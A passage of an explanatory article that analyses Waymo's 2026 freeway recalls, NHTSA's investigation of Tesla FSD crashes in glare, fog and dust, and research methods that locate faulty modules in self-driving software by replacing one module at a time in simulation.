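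Waymo describes both sets of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted on 17 June. It writes that a car may enter a construction zone and drive there at speed because it wrongly prioritises avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" does not recognise the zone. The first reason is an error in weighing competing factors, and the second is an error of perception. The report's separate field for the cause is blank.

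"And/or" could mean that some cars had one fault and some had the other, or that both faults contributed to the same event. It could also mean that Waymo had not yet worked out which fault was responsible. For Phoenix, Waymo says only that the cars did not recognise the signs. It uses the "and/or" explanation for the Bay Area, but doesn't say what the other hazards were.

Elliot Slade, riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in May, told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that lanes were merging and cars were "all over the place". His car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and police chased it. This behaviour alone doesn't show what went wrong. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have recognised it but treated the merging traffic as the greater danger.

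### How two different faults produce the same path

Imagine that another vehicle is merging into the Waymo car's lane and that there is a gap between the cones to one side. The planner gives staying in the lane a cost of 8 because of the merging vehicle. It calculates the cost of moving over as

chance that the other lane is closed × penalty for entering a closed lane

and picks the cheaper option. All the figures in this example are invented.

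| Fault | Estimated chance that the lane is closed | Penalty | Cost of entering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recognition | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Enters |
| Wrong priority | 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 | Enters |
| Some of each | 0.4 | 15 | 6 | Enters |
| Neither | 0.95 | 100 | 95 | Stays |

The car takes the same path in the first three rows. In the third, the expected penalty for entering the closed lane would rise to 14.25 if the estimated chance were raised to 0.95, or to 40 if the penalty were raised to 100. Either repair would keep the car out of the lane, so, as with the school-bus fault, finding that one repair worked would not show that the other part was sound.

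A higher penalty can also hide poor recognition, much as a heavier weight on damage would have hidden the telephone pole's wrong score. In the first row, doubling the penalty to 200 raises the expected penalty for entering to 10, and the car stays in its lane. But the car may also fail to move into an open lane to avoid a crash, because it calculates a 5 percent chance that the lane is closed.

To tell the faults apart, an engineer would first check whether the software had marked the lane as open or closed just before the car moved over. If the lane was marked open, the car had misperceived the scene, even if it had detected every cone. The software might have treated the cones as separate obstacles to steer between without inferring that together they closed the lane. If the lane was marked closed, the engineer would compare the scores the software gave the two paths and check what it had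 predicted about the other hazard.

The engineer could confirm the answer with counterfactual tests, rerunning the event with the lane correctly marked as closed, and then again with the other hazard removed. If the car still entered the lane without the hazard there, it was not doing so to avoid the hazard.

Avoiding a merging vehicle might explain why a car moved suddenly between two cones into a construction zone, but it does not explain well why the car continued at speed once that vehicle was no longer a threat. Either the software still had not recognised the zone, or it had no adequate rule for driving inside one. Waymo's remedy included slowing the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which suggests that the earlier software lacked this response or applied it too weakly.

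### A remedy with several parts

In the June report, Waymo promised software improvements to keep cars out of construction zones and to detect when a car was inside one, along with "additional operational protocols". On 2 July it submitted an updated version of the report with a much fuller account of the remedy. The new software:

- recognised freeway construction zones better
- gave construction zones a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards
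- slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone
- responded better to emergency vehicles in that situation

Waymo had also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and to let remote assistance do more to help a car that entered one. It had started installing the software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. Public freeway rides returned on 29 July, beginning in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

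Waymo did not change its June description of the defect, including the "and/or", and left the cause field blank. It had said in May that the restrictions would last until it could identify the root causes, but its public explanation was no more precise after the repair than before. Its engineers may have known more than the report contains.

Waymo had good reason to change several things together. Construction workers were at risk, and finding out first whether recognition or priority mattered more would have delayed a repair that probably needed both. But any later drop in closed-lane events would not by itself show which change had worked.

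The operational changes also make it harder to tell whether the cars have become better at recognising ramp signs. The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could reduce the number of events there by routing cars around similar closures, without improving the software.

The software changes also depend on each other. Giving construction zones a higher priority and reducing speed have little effect if the software doesn't detect a possible zone, so both changes could fail in any kind of zone where recognition remained poor.

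Waymo could have used simulation to separate the effects of the three changes (recognition, priority and speed). Testing all eight combinations, from none of the changes to all three, on the 13 events from April and May would take 104 simulations, plus repeats to allow for chance variation. If better recognition alone kept the cars out in 12 of the 13 events, for example, it would be the most useful single repair, though the other changes might still provide a backup. Waymo has not published such a comparison.

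### The November incidents

Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again by October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that the company counted eight such events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

On 6 November, between those two sets of events, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that were marked as closed with cones. Waymo added more restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

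California's DMV gives a different date for an event that sounds similar. It told the Associated Press that three cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. These seem more likely to be separate events, because Waymo's own account puts three entries after its 6 November change. In that case, the change failed within days. If they were the same event and the DMV's date is right, the cars entered the zone before Waymo made the change, so the event is not evidence that the change failed.

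The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November and announced the decision on 17 November. It said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones where people were working. The DMV told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that the November incidents had come after an earlier restriction and after corrective actions for similar incidents in May.

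The ban covers both service and driverless testing, and it will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. This requirement concerns how the cars behave, so Waymo could presumably meet it with another set of changes, without publicly identifying which fault was responsible.

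The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo also halted its freeway service in other states. The company kept operating on city streets and planned to continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo's explanation had changed in the closed-lane recall it filed on 19 November. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. That phrase doesn't mention giving too much priority to other hazards. Tiền Phong's Vietnamese newspaper report on the filings, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, similarly says that the eight cars in the first set of events had not correctly identified lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles.

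The June software may have corrected the priority but not enough of the recognition. The new wording is consistent with this, but other explanations are possible. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, whereas the November recall also covers the sixth. Without knowing each car's generation and software version, an outsider can't tell how many of the 11 events were failures of the June remedy. The construction zones may also have been of kinds that Waymo had not tested.

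### A police roadblock that moves

The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November, in which a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Police do this to clear debris or to slow drivers before they reach a crash. Rivers reports that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and police then blocked its way.

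A traffic break may have no cones or signs to mark the lanes as closed, and the road beyond the patrol cars may be empty. A system could detect each patrol car and its lights correctly and still treat it as a slow vehicle to overtake, if it had no rule that a patrol car weaving across the lanes with its lights on closes all of them. The software may also have failed to recognise the lights, or recognised the traffic break but given priority to making progress. The video shows that the car tried to get past, but not which of these was the cause.

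Waymo described the June remedy's improved response to emergency vehicles as taking effect when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. But a traffic break can happen anywhere on a freeway. If the software did not detect a possible construction zone on Interstate 280, the remedy might not have applied, even if it worked as Waymo intended.

### An officer hidden by passing traffic

The second recall of 19 November concerns junctions where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved off without a new signal and hit a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on the car-news site AutoSpies. Tiền Phong gives the same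 sequence and adds that this was the only collision Waymo had linked to the fault.

The car had detected the officer, interpreted the signal correctly and followed it. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found the software did not adequately retain the command while the officer was out of view. This explanation is more specific than the one Waymo gave for the construction-zone events, and it amounts to a missing check. Before the car moved off, the software should have tested whether the officer had released it.

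A system that relies only on what it currently detects can easily make this mistake. While the officer is visible, its description of the scene includes a stop signal. When a passing truck hides the officer, the signal disappears, and the software may treat the junction like any other. The fix is for the software to store the command and obey it until the officer waves the car on or it has good evidence that the officer has stopped directing traffic.

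Engineers would still want to know how the software lost the command. It may have stopped tracking the officer when the truck passed, as Uber's software in Tempe discarded Herzberg's tracking history whenever it reclassified her. Or it may have kept tracking the officer's position but not connected the officer with an instruction that still applied. Better tracking would help only in the first case.

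Storing a command creates the opposite risk. If the officer leaves while hidden behind a truck, a car that waits indefinitely for a release will block the junction. A developer could set a time limit, but a short one would bring back the original fault whenever traffic hid the officer for longer. Asking remote assistance after a delay would be safer, provided the remote agent could see whether the officer was still there.

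The officer's signal was especially important because the car could not see the other vehicle. An officer may see traffic that is hidden from a waiting car, so a junction that looks clear from the car is weak evidence that it is safe to enter.

AutoSpies reports that Waymo began installing the update in mid-September, about four months after the crash. Waymo finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It had started installing its fixes for the telephone pole and the school buses much sooner. AutoSpies also reports that Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how driverless cars should handle manual traffic control. Those discussions partly explain the late recall filing, but not why the software took so long.

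## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust: poor vision or a failed self-check

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes on its own, but Tesla requires "a fully attentive driver", according to Fox Business' *Feds investigating the safety of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' feature*. A driverless Waymo car that can't see well has to slow down, stop or ask for remote assistance, whereas a Tesla can hand over to the driver if the software detects the problem early enough.

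FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road and the objects on it. A separate function, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, should recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras' view and alert the driver. NHTSA has been investigating crashes in these conditions since October 2024 but has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

### Two faults that can coincide

A Tesla driving into low sun can fail to detect a vehicle ahead, which is a misperception. It can also fail to detect that its cameras are no longer reliable, which is closer to a missing check.

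| | Driver gets a timely warning | Warning comes late or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| FSD detects the vehicle ahead | The car brakes, and the warning seems unnecessary | The car brakes, and nobody notices that the self-check failed |
| FSD misses the vehicle ahead | The driver can brake | The car doesn't brake, and the driver may not either |

Most crashes will fall in the bottom right of this table, where both faults occur together. Crash reports are therefore a poor guide to how often either fault occurs alone. It is also hard to name one fault as the cause, because correcting either might have prevented the crash.

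An attentive driver can brake without any warning, but a complacent one, like the operator in Tempe, may not be watching the road. In an earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. It explained that such crashes are often severe when the driver is disengaged and the system can't handle the obstacle, because neither the driver nor the system reacts properly.

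The warning also has to come early. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop, so the warning must come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle.

Detecting poor visibility is difficult for a system that has only cameras, because it presumably has to judge from the images themselves whether they are good enough. Strong glare leaves an obvious white patch, but thin dust may leave a plausible picture of an empty road.

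### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened an investigation into four crashes, covering an estimated 2.4 million cars. Tesla had reported the crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. In the first crash, a Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. According to Notebookcheck, the other three involved Model 3 cars in California, Virginia and Ohio between January and May 2024, and one caused a minor injury.

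On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. This stage could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics, but does not mean NHTSA has found one necessary. The count had risen to nine incidents, with one death and one injury, according to the opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA also planned to analyse six recent incidents that might be related.

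NHTSA narrowed its description of the alleged defect between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 it described a failure of FSD's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility, which could include poor vision, a missing warning or driving too fast for the conditions. In 2026 the agency described a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. A remedy for this narrower defect could improve the warnings without improving the car's ability to see through fog.

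### What the crash records suggest

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras "and/or" did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. As in Waymo's account of the construction zones, "and/or" joins two faults that need different repairs. Engineers would have to improve the detector if the software never recognised the glare, but would look at the rule that triggers alerts if it recognised the glare and alerted the driver too late.

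A car's log could distinguish these possibilities. In its first request for information, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla to count the visibility alerts before each crash, including those the driver could not see or hear. If a log contained an internal alert five seconds before impact but a visible one only half a second before, the detector would have worked and the delay would have occurred afterwards.

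Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions where the warning was late or absent. NHTSA says that "in each of these crashes" FSD either lost track of a lead vehicle or never detected it. The phrase seems to refer to the additional crashes, and it isn't clear whether it covers all nine of the original incidents. In the crashes it does cover, FSD's perception and its warning both failed.

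A vehicle that FSD has followed for ten seconds cannot simply vanish from its lane, so the software could treat a sudden disappearance as a sign that the cameras have a problem. Waymo's software similarly needed to remember that the police officer was there when traffic blocked its view. If FSD never detected the vehicle, it would need other evidence that its view was poor.

Even a clear record of what FSD detected may not fully explain what it did. Newer versions use an end-to-end model, and researchers have to probe inside such a network to find out which information affected the car's driving.

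### The updated detector and three of the nine crashes

Tesla submitted its report on the fatal Rimrock crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day it began developing an update to the degradation detection system. Tesla later told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time.

This is a counterfactual test, although Tesla has not published its method. Engineers could run the new detector on the recorded camera images and see whether it reacts sooner. Replay suits this question because the choice of detector doesn't affect the images until an alert makes the driver act. Replay cannot show whether the driver would have looked up and braked in time.

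Three is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the crashes the update would have prevented than to an estimate. In the other six, the new detector may also have missed the problem or reacted too late, or Tesla may have lacked the data to tell. Poor warnings may still have caused more than three of the crashes, because a better detector than Tesla's might have helped in some of the other six.

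The analysis also doesn't show what better vision would have achieved. Tesla claimed in an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA noted this claim when it closed the first phase. The name suggests that the software works from the camera sensor's raw light readings. If it performs as Tesla claims, it might let FSD detect a vehicle against the sun without needing to warn the driver. It would probably help less in thick fog or dust, which block and scatter light before it reaches the camera.

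On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla another letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking whether photon counting would have improved object detection in each crash. With that answer and the analysis of the updated detector, investigators could compare the two repairs crash by crash. But they would need to know which software each car was running, and in March NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the detector update or which cars had it.

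### How sensitive the self-check should be

A detector that reacts to every patch of sunlight would rarely miss a real problem, but drivers would soon ignore it. In an invented example, the cameras are dangerously impaired for 1,000 of a million minutes of driving. A sensitive setting catches 95 percent of the impaired minutes and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the others. A strict setting catches 60 percent of the impaired minutes and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the others.

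| Setting | Impaired minutes caught | Impaired minutes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 950 | 50 | 19,980 |
| Strict | 600 | 400 | 999 |

With the sensitive setting, more than 95 percent of the alerts are false. The strict setting removes most of the false alerts but misses eight times as many dangerous minutes. Uber faced a similar choice in Tempe when it delayed emergency braking to avoid unnecessary stops.

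NHTSA asked Tesla for these four counts (correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and missed alarms) for two functions called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which appear to be the older and newer detectors. It also asked at what threshold each one reacts and whether Tesla changed the thresholds because of photon counting. Better cameras would justify fewer alerts in glare, but raising a threshold for that reason might also suppress useful alerts in fog.

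The alert can also be a weak point. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, possibly to annoy drivers less often. NHTSA asked for the reasons and any studies of the effect on drivers. A driver looking away from the screen will not see a silent message, even if the detector worked correctly.

### Crashes that nobody labelled

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes involving FSD consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led Tesla to under-report crashes for parts of the period the agency is studying.

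To find relevant cases in a large database, an engineer needs labels showing that a crash happened, that FSD was on and that visibility was poor. If each label were present in 80 percent of these cases, independently of the others, a search using all three would find only about 51 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

If the label for poor visibility came from the car's own degradation detector, a search for it would find the crashes in which the detector worked and miss those in which it failed, which are the ones under investigation. NHTSA's 2024 definition of a relevant crash already included conditions that consumers alleged as well as those the car detected. The July 2026 definition adds conditions identified in a later assessment. It also requires FSD to have been on within 15 seconds of the crash instead of 30, so it may exclude a few crashes that the old definition included.

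Some crashes may never reach the database. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey cites Tesla's acknowledgement that mobile reception and damage to a car's communication system can affect which events it captures. If a crash destroys that system, Tesla receives no automated report, so the gaps may include some of the worst crashes. Other reports arrived late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed, according to an audit that NHTSA (2025) opened in August 2025.

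The nine incidents are therefore a minimum, and the count could rise because Tesla's records improved, even if its cars are no more dangerous. Nobody can turn the count into a fair crash rate either, because that would require the miles FSD drove in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked only for monthly mileage in each driving mode, and identifying the miles driven in those conditions depends on the same uncertain labels.

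Missing labels also make the problem harder to fix. A learned detector needs labelled examples of each condition for training, and engineers need more to test it. NHTSA asked how many images of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla had used for training and testing. A detector could score well overall but fail in dust if dust is rare in the test data.

### Cameras alone or radar as well

Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in mid-2021 and developed the degradation detection system as part of the move to cameras alone. Musk argued on X in 2025 that radar and lidar make a car less safe, because the software cannot determine which sensor is correct when their readings conflict with the cameras. Radar can, for instance, register a bridge or an overhead sign as an obstacle, and the car may then brake unnecessarily. Tesla also points out that humans drive by sight.

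Critics reply that radar can measure the distance and speed of a vehicle that fog or dust hides from a camera. Radar could also help the software notice when the cameras miss something. If the camera images show an empty road and the radar detects something 80 metres ahead, the software has a reason to slow down and alert the driver, even if it can't tell which sensor is right.

*NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of Electrek's coverage, recounts earlier reports that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras and that Musk overruled them. He also reportedly conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

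The papers Tesla gave NHTSA included an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In July NHTSA demanded the emails, test records and other material behind it. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), this points the investigation "straight at" the decision to remove radar. NHTSA more cautiously describes the document as relevant to the design of the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of what cameras alone cannot do. The document is not public, and its title is ambiguous. It might refer to a collection of events in which radar had prevented a crash, which engineers would need in order to test whether cameras could do as well.

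The crashes are evidence that this camera-based system, including its detector and alerts, sometimes failed in common conditions. They can't show whether radar would have prevented them. FSD was not using radar, so investigators have no radar recordings to replay through the software, and they have no comparison group of cars that ran the same software with radar in the same weather.

Many of the Teslas in the Autopilot crashes presumably dated from before mid-2021 and had radar, yet they still hit vehicles and obstacles in front of them. Older car radars often ignored stationary objects because roads are full of harmless ones. Lidar provides its own light, so it should cope better with glare than cameras do, but fog and dust still scatter its laser pulses.

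Measurements of how far FSD can see would be more informative than crash counts. NHTSA asked Tesla how far away its sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would show how fast FSD can safely drive. If the cameras detected a stopped vehicle only 40 metres ahead, a car that reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 7 m/s² could still stop from about 48 mph. A car without radar could therefore be safe in fog if it recognised the fog and slowed down enough. A Tesla that recognised the fog but kept driving at 65 mph would have a fault in how it weighed speed against visibility, in addition to any weakness in its cameras.

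### Tesla's answers and the state of the case

In one of the 24 requests in its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including the claims that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when fog appears. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they were responsible for intervening.

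Tesla had to answer by 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for the question about reducing false alarms and unnecessary braking, because Tesla said it needed more time to gather the studies that supported those changes. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case since then.

Outsiders have seen little of what Tesla has submitted. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argued that competitors could use its answers to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. One later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the case page were either completely blacked out or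 contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

The public knows Tesla's explanation of the crashes mainly through NHTSA's brief summaries. NHTSA asked Tesla in 2024 for its view of the causes and failure mechanisms, but the summaries do not include that view. If the case ends in a recall, Tesla will have to describe the defect publicly, though the recall reports from Cruise and Waymo suggest it could do so without explaining the cause.

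## Experiments that replace one module at a time to find the cause

Companies such as Waymo and Tesla keep most of their software and logs private, so most published experiments on locating faults use open-source systems such as Apollo and Autoware. Researchers can rerun a failure of these systems in a simulator, replacing one module with a substitute that supplies the output the module should have produced. If the failure disappears, it depended on that module's errors.

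Suppose a simulated car hits a stopped van. An engineer would take these steps:

1. Rerun the scenario with the original software to confirm that the crash happens again.
2. Replace the output of one module, such as perception, with the correct output, and leave the other modules running.
3. Rerun the scenario and see whether the car still hits the van.
4. Restore the original module and repeat the test with the next one.

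The engineer can replace perception's output with the correct output from a simulator, which tracks the van's exact position. Switching perception off instead would make the car fail for a different reason, because the planner needs perception's output.

Replacing one module at a time takes more work than searching the log for errors, but many errors in a log make no difference to the drive. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added random errors to the output of one module at a time in 100 normal simulated drives. Shifting or resizing the boxes around detected objects by up to 20 percent caused a failure in only 6 percent of drives on average. Moving the points on predicted paths by up to half a metre caused failures in 17 percent of drives, and moving them by up to a metre caused failures in 45 percent.

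### What "the cause" means when a car brakes too late

A car's braking distance is speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration). At 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), a car needs 16.1 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s² and 28.1 metres at 4 m/s².

Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle at that speed. Its planner brakes at only 4 m/s², although the car can brake at 7, and its perception module detects the obstacle later than it should. Fixing perception means detecting the obstacle as soon as it is visible, and fixing planning means braking at 7 m/s². The table shows what happens in three versions of this crash, ignoring reaction time.

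| Crash | Obstacle visible at | Detected at | Nothing fixed | Only perception fixed | Only planning fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 40 m | 25 m | Hits at 5.0 m/s | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| (b) | 40 m | 15 m | Hits at 10.2 m/s | Stops | Hits at 3.9 m/s | Stops |
| (c) | 25 m | 15 m | Hits at 10.2 m/s | Hits at 5.0 m/s | Hits at 3.9 m/s | Stops |

In crash (a), the car has 25 metres to stop but needs 28.1. As with Waymo's school-bus fault, either repair prevents the crash, so each module's error is a cause, but neither is the only cause. Engineers would need other reasons to choose between the repairs. For example, harder braking might cause more rear-end collisions, while earlier detection would help in many other situations.

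In crash (b), fixing perception is the only single repair that prevents the crash, because the car cannot stop within 15 metres even when braking at 7 m/s². The late detection can therefore reasonably be called "the cause". But the gentle braking made the crash worse, since harder braking would have reduced the impact speed from 10.2 to 3.9 m/s. A test that records only whether the car crashed would not show this difference.

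In crash (c), the late detection and the gentle braking are each sufficient to cause a crash, so correcting only one doesn't prevent it. An engineer who replaced one module at a time, and restored each before testing the next, would find no cause, because the cause is the pair of errors. Uber's three emergency-braking settings in Tempe posed a similar problem.

All three results depend on what counts as correct. If the developer had deliberately limited braking to 4 m/s² for passenger comfort, an engineer might not consider the planner faulty and would never test braking at 7 m/s².

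### An early automated version

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, built an early tool that performs these tests automatically. They used version 7.0 of Apollo in a simulator called LGSVL and created substitutes for four modules:

- For perception, the simulator supplied its own list of objects.
- For prediction, the tool supplied the path that the test scenario had already set for each road user.
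- For localisation, which estimates where the car is, the simulator supplied the true position.
- For control, the simulator moved the car exactly along the planned path.

The planning module has no flawless substitute, because no known planner is certain to find the best path in the time available. Wan and colleagues add that a developer with a flawless planner would not need to debug one. Their tool therefore replaces all the other modules at once. If the failure remains, the tool attributes it to planning. If the failure disappears, the tool tests the other modules one by one.

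To build a test set, the team searched 9,711 accepted changes to Apollo's code and reconstructed six bugs that caused a driving failure. They added two bugs from earlier research and 39 artificial faults. The tool identified the correct module in all 47 cases. It picked out a single faulty message (one output of one module at one moment) in all but one case, where its answer was less than a second off. Each diagnosis took at most about 20 minutes, while an experienced team member often needed half a day or a day to understand one recording.

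The perfect score for modules is less impressive because seven of the eight real bugs were in planning, so a tool that always named planning as the cause would have got seven right. The artificial faults are a better test because they covered all five modules, but the researchers designed each case to have only one faulty module.

For every module except planning, the tool looks for the last output that, if corrected along with all later outputs, could still have prevented the failure. The message it picks can therefore come after the fault began. In crash (b), the fault began when the obstacle became visible at 40 metres, but the tool picks the perception output at about 28 metres, the last point at which braking at 4 m/s² would be enough. The tool finds the message by repeatedly halving the search range, so 1,000 outputs need only about ten reruns.

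Comparing the code that runs in failing and passing tests can become useful again once a single message is isolated. In one case, Apollo stopped for two obstacles that were completely outside its lane. The team compared the lines of code that ran in one bad planning step with those that ran in a good one. This narrowed the search from 400,000 lines to 53, which included the faulty check of whether the car had enough room to pass.

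The tool would give an incomplete diagnosis of two of the braking crashes. In crash (a), correct perception prevents the collision, so the tool would rule out planning and identify perception as the cause. The engineers would not learn that harder braking would also have worked. In crash (c), the car hits the obstacle even with correct perception, so the tool would identify planning as the cause. If the engineers then fixed only the planner, the car would still crash. They would have to run the tool again on the corrected software to find that perception was also at fault.

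### How often several modules are at fault

Wan and colleagues argue that two independent faults will rarely cause the same failure. They cite a figure of up to 18,000 miles between disengagements for Waymo and infer that a particular bug has a chance of less than 1 in 18,000 of appearing within a mile. They then square that chance to estimate how often two bugs would appear together. This calculation works only if the faults appear rarely and are unrelated. A planner that brakes too gently does so on every drive, and a single unusual vehicle can cause errors in both perception and prediction.

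Wang, Cheng and colleagues found evidence that joint faults are common, at least in Pylot, an open-source research system they tested in the CARLA simulator. They ran two older programs that search for dangerous scenarios and checked which modules had made errors shortly before each collision. They could not attribute 47 of the 98 failures from one program to a single faulty module, or 190 of the 265 from the other. In most of these failures, several modules made errors. Some of those errors may have been harmless, so the figures don't show how many failures needed more than one repair.

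Their program, MoDitector, searches for failures in which only one chosen module makes errors. It repeatedly alters the weather and the movements of other vehicles, and keeps the changes that both bring the car closer to a collision and increase the chosen module's errors relative to those of the other modules. It judges each module based on the input it received. For example, if perception places a vehicle one metre too far left, MoDitector shifts the vehicle's true path one metre left before comparing it with the prediction, to avoid counting perception's error as a prediction error.

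MoDitector found 216.7 such failures on average across four modules and four starting scenarios, compared with 79.0 for the best of three other methods. It found 75.3 for prediction but only 14.3 for control. These figures measure how many useful test cases it produced, not how accurately it diagnosed them. MoDitector doesn't rerun a failure with the suspected module corrected, so it offers weaker evidence of cause than a replacement test.

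MoDitector's check on planning can also find an error when the planner isn't at fault. It counts an error whenever the planned path runs into a detected object. In crash (b), a car that detects the obstacle at 15 metres can't stop in time even when braking at 7 m/s². Unless the car could steer around the obstacle, any plan would count as an error. MoDitector would then probably discard the crash as having two faulty modules, although fixing perception alone would prevent it.

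### Joint faults within perception

*Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement method for failures with several causes and applies it to the part of Autoware that combines camera and lidar data. A neural network looks for objects in the lidar points, while a simpler algorithm groups nearby points into clusters. Some versions add a camera detector. Later modules merge the results and track each object.

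Because of this design, Autoware can miss an object in several ways at once. In one real case, it failed to detect traffic cones. The neural network sometimes missed a cone, and a later filter discarded cones that the network had found, so engineers had to fix both faults to make that branch work. The clustering and camera branches also had faults, but one working branch would have been enough, so engineers could choose which to repair. The faults within a branch resemble crash (c), where both repairs are necessary, while the choice of branch resembles crash (a), where either repair works.

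The method starts where branches merge. It corrects the output of the shortest branch and checks whether the merged result is now right. If so, it keeps that branch and sets the others aside. Otherwise, it rules that branch out and continues with the others, or identifies the merging module as faulty. It then splits the remaining chain of modules in half and corrects the first half to see whether the second half also contains a fault. It examines the first half separately, so that a fault further along can't hide one near the start.

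The researchers recreated seven groups of real Autoware faults in CARLA. They measured precision, the share of blamed modules that were at fault, and recall, the share of faulty modules that the method found. Both averaged about 95 percent. They also planted artificial faults to compare their method with the earlier tool from Wan and colleagues. The new method's recall was 97.5 percent with one planted fault and 89.8 percent with two, while the older tool's was 91.2 percent and 43 percent. The older tool identifies only one module, so its recall with two faults can't exceed 50 percent, and 43 percent is close to the best it could have achieved.

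The main results use a generous scoring rule, which compares each answer with the closest acceptable repair. When the researchers counted every faulty module in every branch, the combined score for precision and recall fell from 97.5 to 78.3 percent in the version with a camera. The method is therefore better at finding one set of repairs that works than at listing every faulty module.

It also assumes that every fault in a chosen branch is enough by itself to cause the failure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues leave open how to handle "collaborative" faults, which cause a failure only in combination, and say they found none in Autoware's records. But the branches themselves seem to combine this way, because the traffic cone goes missing only when all of them fail.

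The team also tried the method on a real car, which had failed to detect a pedestrian standing about 13 metres ahead, right beside a stationary vehicle. When the researchers replaced the clustering module's output, the pedestrian appeared in the final list of objects. This is useful evidence from outside a simulator that the replacement improved perception, but it doesn't show that the car would have driven differently.

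### Changing the surroundings and the settings

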